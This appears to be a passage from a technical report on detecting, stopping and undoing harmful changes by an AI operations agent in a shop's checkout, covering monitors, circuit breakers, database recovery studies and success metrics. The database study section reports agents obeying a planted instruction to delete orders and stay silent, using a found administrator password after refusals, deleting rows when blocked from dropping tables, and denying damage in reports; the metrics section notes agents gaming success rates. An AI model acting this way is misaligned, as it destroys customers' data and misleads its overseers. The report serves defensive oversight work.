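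The checker also needs information about what the agent is acting on. When agents cancelled jobs by ID, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations even with the rules stated, but only 4% when they could also read the tool outputs. Run 212 deletes queue entries by ID, so a checker that sees only the IDs can't distinguish a duplicate from a genuine order. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its classifier because they can contain planted text. The shop's gateway could avoid this conflict between context and security by passing on only fixed fields, such as the order number, time and amount.

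Combining detectors helps when they miss different failures, but it also combines their false alarms. Dubey's judge caught every run in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted data, while the monitor caught all the runs with corrupted data.

An agent can stop before finishing a task and still give a fluent answer, which makes the failure hard to notice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied such failures in customer-service agents. A language-model judge labelled 99% of all runs as failures, so its labels did little to separate failed runs from successful ones. The best detector measured how far the model's internal activity was from that in successful runs. It gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An operator can't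 measure that activity in a closed model but can count the steps in each run, which reached 71.6%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to choose which runs people review. For example, an engineer could read the 20 most unusual runs each month.

A classifier trained on labelled failures might do better, but the shop has few failures to train one on. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) built labelled sets of 4,275 and 894 runs for this purpose, whereas the checkout produces about four harmful runs a month.

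### Detection delay

Damage continues until a person or a program detects it and stops it. Suppose an agent deletes ten queue entries a second, software checks the queue once a minute, and cutting off access takes another five seconds. The agent could delete up to 650 entries before it is stopped. If it deletes only 40, it finishes in four seconds, and the alarm comes too late to prevent the loss. For comparison, the PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds.

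The shop can make the alarm useful by slowing deletions down, because a single request that deletes everything leaves no time to intervene. If the gateway allows ten deletions at a time and checks the queue after each batch, the shop loses at most ten orders to a mistake that the check can recognise.

Many agent failures also end too quickly for a monitor that needs several steps of evidence. In 771 failed runs from an outside benchmark, Dubey found that 61% ended within three steps of the first error. Neither of the two detectors compared caught any of these. The CUSUM-based monitor caught 51% of failures that continued for nine steps or more, but those were only 6.9% of the total. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a run in which the agent went wrong at step 1, but the detector gave no high score until step 11, when the agent reported that it was stuck.

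An early alarm still has to trigger an effective response. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In a third of them, the fault was detected but the response never removed the bad state.

### Checks before, during and after an action

| Timing | Evidence available | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The request, the permitted scope, a trial run | Deletions and other changes that are hard to undo | The actual effect may differ |
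| During a run | The steps and changes so far | Loops and damage that builds up | Too late for damage done in one call |
| After an action | The new state and the service's health | Easily reversed changes, such as the pool size | Can't prevent the harm |

Wu and colleagues show that a trial run can greatly reduce how often a monitor blocks harmless commands. The same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy, gives a language model a short report of what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks but blocked only 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. It blocked just as many when it had to predict the effects from the code, so the improvement came from observing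 the effects.

Another system in the comparison showed the agent its changes afterwards and left the agent to undo them. Harm remained in 35.3% of dangerous tasks with this system, compared with 7.8% with Caper.

Caper's approval decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds, and its sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. But Caper can discard only changes inside its isolated copy, so it can't discard a deletion sent to the live order queue. For such changes, the queue service itself has to offer a trial mode.

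### Google's control plane

Google requires this trial mode in every system that its agents change. The agents send requests to Actus, a control plane that decides whether and how to carry them out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the following parts, applied here to the checkout.

1. **Plan.** The agent chooses an action from a filtered list. Actus fills in the details, such as "roll back storefront 17 from release 8.4 to 8.3".
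2. **Dry run.** The target system reports what the change would do without making it.
3. **Justification check.** The action has to address an open incident, so a rollback with no alert behind it fails.
4. **Concurrent-action check.** Actus looks for other changes in progress that could collide with this one, such as an engineer's repair.
5. **Risk score.** The score reflects current conditions, including other deployments and incidents, the remaining error budget and the time of day. A change that is safe at night may be dangerous at peak traffic.
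6. **Automatic downgrade.** If the risk is high or the live system looks abnormal, Actus changes an L3 request to L2 and asks a person to approve it.
7. **Polling.** After making the change, Actus keeps checking whether it succeeded.
8. **Emergency stop.** Engineers can press a "Red Button" to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

The design puts most of its checks before the change, where they are most useful. But a dry run would show that 43 queue entries are about to disappear without showing that three of them are genuine orders. Google also gives no miss or false-alarm rates for Actus, so it is hard to judge how well the checks work. The downgrade seems particularly useful because it reserves human attention for risky moments. If it applied to 5% of the shop's runs, engineers would review 20 a month instead of 400.

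### Circuit breakers and emergency stops

A circuit breaker is software that halts an agent after a set number of warning signs and keeps it halted until somebody resets it. Claude Code has a simple version. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. The checkout agent normally runs with no user present, so a similar rule could end its run halfway through a repair.

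The shop also needs a breaker that covers all runs together. A faulty model update or a burst of forged alerts could cause many bad rollbacks, even if each run stays within its own limits. The breaker could halt the workflow if agents roll back more than five storefronts in an hour.

Both the breaker and the emergency stop should act at the gateway, where the agent can't switch them off. The gateway should refuse new requests, cancel waiting ones and revoke the agent's token. Killing the agent's process isn't enough, because requests it has already sent may still take effect.

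When to stop a run depends on the change it is making. The gateway should halt a batch of deletions immediately. Halting a release rollback halfway could leave two versions running, so it's usually safer to let the rollback finish before blocking the next step.

### Testing the detector

The shop can test its detector with seeded harmful runs, in which a script replaces the agent on the copy of the checkout and makes a known harmful change. Some should be subtle, such as deleting three genuine orders among 40 duplicates, because almost any detector will catch an emptied queue. The shop should also withhold some of these runs from the detector's developers. Anthropic did this with attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research, and its strengthened classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed.

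| Measure | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | All 29 seeded runs of each type |
| Healthy runs flagged | None of 149 |
| Time to detect | Before the second batch of deletions |
| Time to stop | No new change more than five seconds after the alarm |
| Harm prevented | At least 90% of forbidden deletions blocked before any order is lost |
| State after an interruption | Passes the state check wherever the run stops |

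At 95% confidence, a detector that catches 29 out of 29 abnormal runs has a miss rate of at most 10%, and one that raises no alarms on 149 healthy runs has a false-positive rate of at most 2%. The detector in the base-rate example would have about a 5% chance of passing either test, so the shop needs one with error rates clearly below those limits.

For the last requirement, the shop interrupts healthy runs during and after each of the three mutations, which gives six cases. After each interruption, every server should be running the same release, the pool size should be either the old or the new value, and every genuine order should still exist, in the queue or in a saved copy. The handover to the engineer should list which changes took effect. If the state isn't safe, the engineer has to repair it, so the shop should change where the gateway stops the run and repeat the test.

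The shop should also switch the detector off during a test run to check that the gateway then refuses further changes. Otherwise, the gateway would treat a crashed detector the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

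## Rollback and recovery of changed data and systems

Stopping an agent doesn't undo the changes it has already made. The shop may still have the wrong release running, a pool of the wrong size and three genuine orders missing from the queue. How well the shop can recover depends on the kind of change and what it saved beforehand.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) formally defines three types of action. An action is reversible if a second action returns the system exactly to its earlier state. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action leaves the system in an acceptable state, as a refund does after a wrong charge. It is irreversible if no further action can achieve either result, except at a prohibitive cost.

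| Action in the checkout workflow | Class | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Change the pool size from 50 to 60 | Reversible | Set it to 50 again |
| Roll back release 8.4 to 8.3 | Usually reversible | Deploy 8.4 again |
| Delete queue entries after saving a copy | Compensable | Put the entries back, late |
| Delete queue entries without a copy | Irreversible | None |
| Restore a release with a security hole that an attacker then uses | Irreversible | None, because the shop can't recall stolen data |

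*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever made the change can write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. If an agent deletes a customer's order from a queue, a saved copy of the queue meets the first condition, but the third fails once the customer notices the missing order and buys elsewhere.

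They also add a class for hard-to-recover actions, where recovery needs another person or an open-ended effort. Under their suggested policy, an agent may carry out a reversible action and then notify people. It needs approval or a pre-approved budget for a compensable action, must ask every time before a hard-to-recover action, and never takes an irreversible action by itself.

Classifying an action takes judgement. Sufi rated 148 agent tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI, and only 75 of the ratings matched the project's draft labels. Another 67 were stricter than those labels, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The shop should therefore test whether it can reverse each action instead of inferring this from the tool's name.

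### Four recovery methods and their gaps

A transaction groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. One command can cancel the whole group until the database commits it, but has no effect afterward. An agent can easily miss its chance to cancel. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a database tool committed each update before it returned, so the agent could no longer cancel the update. A database transaction also can't cover the rollback of a software release, which happens in another system.

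A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. Restoring it discards every change made since then. A snapshot stored in the same place as the data can be lost along with it, as happened at PocketOS.

Point-in-time restore combines a backup with a log of every later change. The database loads the backup and replays the log up to just before the mistake. The shop can find that moment in the trace. Logging has to be turned on beforehand. Kaya and colleagues note that MySQL keeps a log by default, but operators have to turn on log archiving in PostgreSQL and the log itself in MariaDB.

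The restore also removes everything written after the chosen moment. Suppose an agent deletes three genuine orders at 14:07 on Monday and a customer complains at 16:00 on Tuesday. If the shop takes 100 orders an hour, returning the whole database to 14:06 on Monday would lose nearly 2,600 later orders to recover three. The shop should restore the backup to a separate database and copy the three orders from it into the live queue.

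A saga, an idea from a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, suits jobs that span several systems. It splits a job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If the third step fails, software runs the compensating actions for the second and then the first. In the checkout workflow, if the queue cleanup failed, the software would restore the old pool size and then redeploy the faulty release, 8.4. The shop therefore has to decide in advance which completed steps to keep.

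Somebody also has to supply the compensations. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system in which a language model writes them while it plans the job. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that an agent that waits until something fails has to find both the right operation and its inputs. The checkout's gateway can avoid that search by saving the old value before it forwards each change. Sagas are still difficult to use when several agents act at once, because undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

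Restoring the agent's own memory can cause new damage. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that creates a cloud credential and crashes before recording it. After a restore from an earlier checkpoint, the agent has no record of the credential and creates a second one. The gateway should therefore store the idempotency keys, so that restoring the agent can't erase them. Few researchers have worked on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on persistent agents and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

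### Scripted mistakes in four databases

Kaya and colleagues measured how much database damage operators can undo. In the first part of their study, Layer A, scripts rather than AI made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or running a staging cleanup on production, in PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The researchers varied the permissions, ran each mistake with and without a backup, and then tried to recover the data.

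Without a backup, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and database permanently destroyed protected rows, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor documents. The databases differed on only one mistake, in which a script dropped a table inside a transaction and then rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB lost it because they had committed automatically before the drop.

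The documented backup recipes worked under ideal conditions. The researchers took each backup right after loading the data, and nobody made legitimate changes before the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by the mistake survived the restore because the backup covered only the application's data. After a restore, the shop should check the list of accounts as well as the orders.

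Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its job needs. The account in this test could change rows but couldn't drop tables or alter their structure. The test compared this restriction with a filter that blocks commands matching dangerous patterns. SQLite has no user accounts, so excluding it leaves 53 combinations that lost data.

| Kind of mistake | Combinations that lost data | Prevented by least privilege | Prevented by the filter |
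|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dropping a table inside a transaction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Dropping a table with a found administrator password | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistaking production for staging | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Disguising a command to evade the filter | 3 | 0 | 0 |

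The same team wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week, so the filter's total of 38 may overstate its advantage over least privilege, which totaled 29. Neither method distinguishes a correct deletion from a wrong one when the two deletions use the same permitted command. The checkout agent needs permission to delete queue entries, so least privilege would do little to protect genuine orders in the queue.

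### Live agents in nine databases

In Layer B, six small open-weight models acted as agents on a fictional shop's data in nine database and messaging systems, for 9,468 trials in total. They received requests such as freeing disk space or cleaning up staging, with no warning about the hazards. Every fiftieth production record carried a protected marker. Nobody had prepared backups, and a trial counted as a permanent loss if the agent destroyed or wrongly altered protected records and the system's own undo couldn't bring them back.

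The table covers the four main models, with 432 trials per system under each permission setup. "Original rows" leaves out a spare copy of the orders table that the researchers placed in the same database.

| System | Any protected rows lost, default setup | Any protected rows lost, least privilege | Original rows lost, default setup | Original rows lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
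| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No accounts | 6.3% | No accounts |

Agents working on Cassandra destroyed protected rows in 14.4% of default trials and were no more careful than agents on the other databases. However, Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and those snapshots recovered all the lost data. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. The recovery test began within seconds of the loss, so an operator who noticed it later would recover less.

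In 215 of the 392 default trials with a permanent loss, only the spare copy was lost. In most of these, the agent was asked to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy. The agent followed a bad instruction, but a shop that relied on that copy would still have lost its backup.

Least privilege eliminated the loss of original rows on Valkey and Kafka, where it blocked the commands that caused most of that loss. It made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, where the agent could still delete or alter rows. In the disk-space task, agents that were refused permission to empty or drop a table deleted its rows instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

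Many of the remaining losses came from an instruction, planted in a customer support note, for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse, agents that read the note obeyed it 35% to 48% of the time. On most of the other systems, agents rarely read the note, so the low rates there don't show that agents resisted the instruction.

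The researchers had also left an administrator's password in a database table. In the task they built to test whether agents would use it, no agent found the password in 288 trials, although agents tried to guess an administrator account in 127 of them and failed every time. In the other tasks, restricted agents came across the password in 106 trials and used it in 24, almost always after the database had refused a command. In 18 of those 24 trials, the agent used the password to make a change to a table's structure that the user had requested but the agent's own account couldn't make, and in two others the agent permanently destroyed data.

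In at least 149 of 739 trials with damage (20%), the agent left no report that an engineer could have used to decide what to restore. In 123 of these, the agent wrote no report at all, nearly always because it had used up its 15 turns. In at least 26 of the 616 reports that agents did write, they missed or denied the damage. Kaya and colleagues recommend comparing the database's state before and after the agent runs.

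These loss rates don't carry over to a current operations agent. The study used synthetic data and tested only models small enough to run on a laptop. Those models finished only 8% to 26% of routine tasks on Valkey, MongoDB and Kafka. The setup also raised the losses. The researchers loaded MySQL's data with MySQL's log switched off, so the log couldn't be used to rebuild the data. On Valkey, production data was in the database where every connection starts, and 23 of the 57 default losses were wipes meant for staging.

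Several results, including the figures for original rows, the password uses outside the dedicated task and the recovery tests on Cassandra and ClickHouse, come from analyses that the researchers added after seeing the first tables. Trials also cluster by task, and no single system's improvement in original rows under least privilege is significant under the strictest statistical test. The mechanisms are more dependable than the percentages, because a missing permission blocks a command from any model and Cassandra takes its snapshot however competent the agent is.

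### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built undo into an operations agent. STRATUS treats each repair plan as a transaction on the whole system and follows a rule called transactional no-regression: keep a repair only if it leaves the system no worse than before. It measures how bad things are with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

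The weights w₁ to w₃ are positive, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down. Each repair then goes through six steps.

1. STRATUS locks the system so that only one of its agents can make changes.
2. Software checks each command. It rejects any that STRATUS can't undo, or replaces it with one that STRATUS can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Where the platform allows, the agent first does a dry run.
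3. STRATUS records the state and its severity before the first change.
4. The agent runs at most 20 commands, and software puts each change on a stack.
5. STRATUS measures severity again. If the system has crashed or severity has risen, an undo agent reverses the changes, latest first.
6. STRATUS checks that the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and all components are healthy. If any check fails, it returns to the original state and tries another plan, up to nine times.

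In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and severity returns to 15.

| Version, running GPT-4o | Solved on AIOpsLab | Solved on ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
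| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

On AIOpsLab, the best competing agent solved six problems. Undo seems to have helped because a failed repair often left the system harder to fix. Undo made no difference on ITBench, where agents had little need for it because restarting the affected components cleared the fault in eight problems. A restart wouldn't clear a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

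The samples are small and GPT-4o is an old model. A better agent needs fewer attempts and may gain less from undo. In the later SREGym tests with Sonnet 4.6, Stratus did slightly better than Claude Code on older problems and worse on the rest. Evidence from live systems is also limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that every production report on operations agents came from the operator that built the agent, and that none had been independently replicated.

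The no-regression rule is also limited to the states between transactions, so customers still experience a severity of 30 while a bad repair is running. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems, and at least five times on more than 30%. Every failed attempt could affect customers on the live checkout.

The severity score also doesn't count lost data, so STRATUS could keep a repair that deleted three genuine orders along with the duplicates. The shop could fix this by setting severity to infinity whenever a genuine order is missing.

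The guarantee depends on undoing each change exactly, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge isn't possible for every change in a real cloud system. It also depends on nobody else making changes during the repair, and the lock doesn't stop an engineer from making them at a console.

### When other changes come in between

Engineers and release software keep changing a system after a fault appears. Suppose release 8.4 introduces a bug, 8.5 closes a security hole, and 8.6 corrects a tax calculation before an alert exposes the bug. Going back to 8.3, the last version known to work, would remove both fixes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem, after the developers' term for a proposed code change. They expect it to get worse at Google as AI writes more code.

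Google's first solution is a feature flag, a switch that turns off one piece of code without changing the release. It works only if the developers put the faulty code behind a flag beforehand. The second is to fix forward by having an AI write a small patch and releasing it as 8.7. This keeps the two fixes but puts new code into production during an emergency, and the checkout agent has no permission to write code. The shop can let the agent roll back only while the faulty release is still the newest, and have the gateway escalate every other case.

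The request should also name the release it is meant to remove. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague saved a code change after the agent had saved its own. The command to undo the latest change then removed the colleague's change instead of the agent's.

Undoing an agent's change to data can also erase later changes. Waghmare and Sufi had a script edit a file after the agent did, then tried to undo only the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases. In the four cases where the two edits touched different paragraphs, a merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. In the other four, it left the file for a person to resolve. For database rows, a conditional update restored the old value only if the row had not changed since the agent's update.

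In another test, the agent created a table, somebody else added a row, and undoing the agent's change by dropping the table erased that row. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state alone would have passed. The organization running the agent has to check both that the damage is gone and that later work is still there. These tests used a few hand-picked examples, so they show that an undo can destroy later work but not how often this happens.

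### Rollback time and lost data

Rollback time runs from the detection of a harmful change until a state check confirms that the system is acceptable again. It includes deciding what to do, finding the right backup, restoring it and checking the result. Timing shouldn't stop when the restore command finishes, because the restored system may still be missing orders or contain an unknown administrator account.

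The amount of recent data the shop loses is measured separately from recovery time. Engineers usually call the limit on recovery time the recovery time objective and the limit on lost data the recovery point objective. The table uses the earlier example of three orders deleted on Monday at 14:07 and noticed missing on Tuesday at 16:00, with invented times for each method.

| Method | Rollback time | Later orders lost |
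|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole database from Monday's 02:00 snapshot | 20 minutes | About 3,800 |
| Return the whole database to 14:06 on Monday | 1 hour | About 2,600 |
| Restore to a separate copy and take only the three orders | 90 minutes | None |

The fastest method, restoring everything to its state just before the agent's change, is by far the worst here. It would make more sense if the agent had destroyed the whole queue and the shop had noticed within a minute.

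Rollback time doesn't include the 26 hours before the complaint, so the shop should also record the detection delay. A long delay can also make the change impossible to undo. ClickHouse's eight-minute recovery window, for example, would have closed well before the customer called.

### The restore drill

In a restore drill, people deliberately make a harmful change and then practice recovering from it.

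| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who runs it? | An on-call engineer who didn't build the workflow, with only the written instructions and the trace |
| How often? | Monthly, and after any change to the agent, the database or the backup settings |
| From what state? | A copy of the live system, after a seeded harmful run and two more hours of ordinary orders |
| With which backup? | The one the shop would use in a real incident |
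| What counts as a pass? | All earlier and later genuine orders present, the right release and pool size, no unknown accounts |
| What does the shop record? | Rollback time, orders lost and any step where the instructions were wrong |

The agent should be off during the drill, since the shop may have to recover from something the agent did, and because engineers get less practice at repairs once an agent handles most of them. Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever a new prompt, tool or workflow affects, and the extra drills after changes follow that advice. A new permission, for example, could let the agent change a table that the backup doesn't cover.

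The two hours of ordinary orders make the drill harder than Kaya and colleagues' recovery tests, which had no later work to preserve. The engineer shouldn't know in advance which orders the script deleted and should have to find them by comparing the trace, the backup and the live queue.

Backups belong in a separate account, under credentials that the agent can't read, and a rule should block anyone from deleting them for a set period, such as 30 days. During each drill, the engineer should try to delete a backup with the agent's own credentials and confirm that the deletion fails. The engineer should also try logging in to administrator accounts with default passwords, because agents in the database study guessed at such accounts.

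Twelve successful monthly drills rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The shop can collect evidence faster by having software restore the latest backup to an empty copy every night and count the orders. After ten months without a failure, it would have the 299 results needed to rule out a 1% failure rate, if the nights were independent. They aren't fully, because the same settings produce every backup. A nightly restore can't show whether an engineer can find the right backup during an outage, so the shop still needs the monthly drill.

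## Service-level objectives for a workflow: success, time and rollback

A restore drill measures recovery under prepared conditions. Once the agent runs without approval, the shop also needs to know how often live runs succeed, how long customers wait for a repair and how much damage the agent does. These measures are service-level indicators, and each needs an exact numerator, denominator and measuring point. Otherwise, two people can calculate different success rates from the same month's data.

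### Six indicators for the checkout

An eligible incident is any alert that matches the workflow's trigger, whether or not the agent acted on it.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Measuring point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | Incidents that the agent repaired or correctly escalated | All eligible incidents | State check when the run ends |
| Harmful-change rate | Runs that left damage or an out-of-scope change | All runs started | State check, then complaints for 30 days |
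| Time to completion | Incidents with a working checkout within 20 minutes | All eligible incidents | From the alert to a passed check, whoever finished the repair |
| Rollback time | Harmful changes reversed within an hour | All harmful changes, including permanent ones | From detection to a passed state check |
| Escalation rate | Incidents the agent handed to a person | All eligible incidents | At the handover |
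| Recurrence | Repaired faults that returned to the same storefront within 20 days | All repaired incidents | 20 days after each repair |

The recurrence period is based on the Microsoft email study, in which nearly all recurring incidents came back within 20 days. A month's recurrence figure is therefore final only 20 days after the month ends. The harmful-change rate can also change later. If a customer reports a lost order three weeks after a run, the shop has to reclassify that run as both harmful and failed.

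Some benchmarks measure harm per action instead of per run. Tian and colleagues divide out-of-scope actions by all the changes an agent made, and found rates from 0% to 35%. An agent can lower that rate by making extra harmless changes, so measuring harm per run is safer for the shop.

### One month, five success rates

Suppose a month's 400 eligible incidents ended as follows.

| Ending | Incidents |
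|---|---|
| Repaired, passed the state check | 364 |
| Escalated correctly | 28 |
| Escalated needlessly | 2 |
| Reported as repaired, failed the state check | 1 |
| Timed out | 2 |
| Abandoned halfway | 1 |
| Agent never started | 2 |

The success rate depends on which of these the shop counts.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only runs that the agent reported as repaired | 364 ÷ 365 | 99.7% |
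| All runs started, except escalations | 364 ÷ 368 | 98.9% |
| All runs started, correct escalations count as successes | 392 ÷ 398 | 98.5% |
| All eligible incidents, correct escalations count as successes | 392 ÷ 400 | 98.0% |
| All eligible incidents, only repairs count as successes | 364 ÷ 400 | 91.0% |

Only the first rule would meet a 99% objective. That rule leaves out every run the agent didn't finish, so the agent could improve its score by giving up on hard cases. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, warn that a system can raise its apparent accuracy by attempting only easy incidents or passing unresolved work to people. They recommend reporting both attempted and eligible cases.

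The fourth rule suits the objective best. Zhao and colleagues argue that a well-judged escalation is a correct outcome, and treating it as a failure would reward an agent for guessing. An engineer can judge each escalation against the written operating envelope. But the shop should publish the 91.0% next to the fourth rule's figure, because an agent that escalated every incident, even those inside its envelope, might still persuade a lenient reviewer that most of the escalations were correct.

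A run counts as a failure if it passes its time limit, even if its last command works a minute later, or if it has a start record but no end record. The team can exclude a run that an engineer stopped for planned maintenance, but only under a rule written before the month began. Several alerts or attempts for one fault should count as one incident.

The denominator should also include faults that disappear before the agent acts. Tian and colleagues count every injected fault, even if its symptoms vanish before the next measurement, so that a fast repair doesn't exclude a case.

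### Deadlines and percentiles instead of averages

Suppose the agent's 364 repairs each took 10 minutes, and the other 36 incidents waited two hours for an engineer. The mean is just under 20 minutes, which would meet a 20-minute target even though 9% of incidents left the checkout broken for two hours. The median is 10 minutes, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of incidents end, is two hours.

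Incident times usually have this lopsided shape. In the VOID, a database of incident reports, most durations are short and a few are very long, according to the software news site InfoQ. Davidovič used simulation in *Incident Metrics in SRE* to show that mean time to recovery is a poor basis for decisions or for tracking trends. According to *measuring incidents*, a later discussion of that work, the simulation compared samples of roughly 50 to 300 incidents. When durations fell by 10%, the mean didn't reliably show it, and it sometimes appeared to improve when nothing had changed. Larger samples help, but the shop's 400 incidents a month are barely above that range.

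Any average also needs a time for every incident, and failed runs don't have one. In the benchmark by Tian and colleagues, Codex running GPT-5.6 Luna had the fastest median repair time, 411 seconds, but that median covers only the 2.3% of faults that it repaired. A deadline avoids this problem because an incident without a completion time counts as a miss. In the example month, 91% of incidents met the 20-minute deadline.

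Percentiles need enough data as well. With 13 incidents a day, a daily 95th percentile is roughly the day's slowest repair, so a monthly figure makes more sense. The shop may have only one or two harmful changes a month, which is too few for any percentile of rollback time, so it should list each one against the one-hour deadline.

A bad repair can also produce a fast time. If the clock stops when the alert clears, an agent that empties the order queue in two minutes scores better than one that spends ten minutes removing only the duplicates. Run 212 took just over ten minutes, and nearly half of that was the final check, so an agent that skipped the check would look almost twice as fast.

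Repeated faults also distort the success and time figures. An agent that restarts a faulty release five times in a week could record five two-minute successes, while an agent that rolls it back once records a single ten-minute success. Timing should therefore stop only when the state check passes, and if the fault recurs, the earlier success should no longer count.

### How delivery measures compare

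Many software teams already track measures from DORA, a research programme on software delivery. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines five of them. Two cover the speed and frequency of releases, and the other three resemble the agent's indicators.

| DORA measure | Current definition | Closest indicator for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention | Harmful-change rate |
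| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from such a deployment | Time to completion |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and follow a production incident | Recurrence, loosely |

The second measure used to be "mean time to recover". DORA changed it in 2023 because the old definition mixed failures caused by a software change with outside events such as a data-centre outage (Harvey, *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, 2026). DORA added the rework rate in 2024. The newer recovery measure fits the checkout well because every incident in the workflow should begin with a bad release.

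The change fail rate is a weaker match. It counts only changes that lead to immediate intervention, so it would miss a deleted order that nobody has noticed. Mixing the agent's changes with ordinary releases can also lower the rate when the releases are no better. Suppose the shop makes 4,000 releases a month and 400 fail, a rate of 10%. If the agent's 400 rollbacks also count as deployments and four of them fail, the rate drops to 404 ÷ 4,400, or 9.2%. Harvey advises against blending the measures across teams, and against making any of them a goal because people will then game it.

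### What an error budget can detect

A 99% success objective on 400 incidents a month permits four failures, but whether an agent meets it in a given month depends partly on luck. If incidents are independent, an agent with a true success rate of 99% will have more than four failures in about 37% of months. An agent whose rate has dropped to 98% will still have four or fewer in about 10% of months.

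| Window | Failures permitted | Agent at 99.5% exceeds the budget | Agent at 99% exceeds it | Agent at 98% stays within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month, 400 incidents | 4 | 5% | 37% | 10% |
| Quarter, 1,200 incidents | 12 | 0.9% | 42% | 0.5% |
| Year, 4,800 incidents | 48 | Under 0.01% | 46% | Under 0.01% |

A longer window makes it much easier to recognise an agent whose performance has slipped. But as the window lengthens, the chance that an agent performing exactly at its target will exceed its budget rises towards 50%. The monitoring company Coralogix similarly notes in *Design reliable SLOs* that a service running exactly at its target has used its whole budget and isn't in a healthy state. The shop should therefore set an objective looser than the performance it expects, such as 99% for an agent that normally achieves 99.5%.

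Longer windows also react more slowly. At eight failures a month, the degraded agent would use up a monthly budget in about two weeks and a quarterly budget in six. A rolling window always covers the most recent period, such as the last 28 days. With that window, four failures on one Monday count against the budget for four weeks. They then drop out together, and the budget recovers overnight whether or not anyone has fixed the agent.

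Pooling workflows gives more data without a longer wait. Suppose the shop combines the checkout with nine other workflows that run equally often, for a total of 4,000 runs and 40 permitted failures a month. If a faulty model update lowers the success rate of all ten to 98%, the expected number of failures is 80, and the pool will almost certainly exceed its budget. But if only the checkout falls to 98% while the others stay at 99.5%, the expected number is 26, and the pool will look healthy. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends pooling services that can fail in the same way, which for agents could mean workflows that use the same model and gateway.

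Splitting the data has the opposite effect. If 20 equally busy storefronts each had a separate objective, each would have 20 incidents a month and a budget of 0.2 failures, so one failure would use five times the budget.

### Burn rates at low volume

The burn rate is the observed failure rate divided by the failure rate the objective permits. At a burn rate of 1, the service uses up its budget at the end of the period. At 2, it does so halfway through.

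Google suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in one hour (a burn rate of 14.4) or 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6). It suggests a less urgent ticket for 10% in three days. A second, shorter window stops each alert soon after the errors end.

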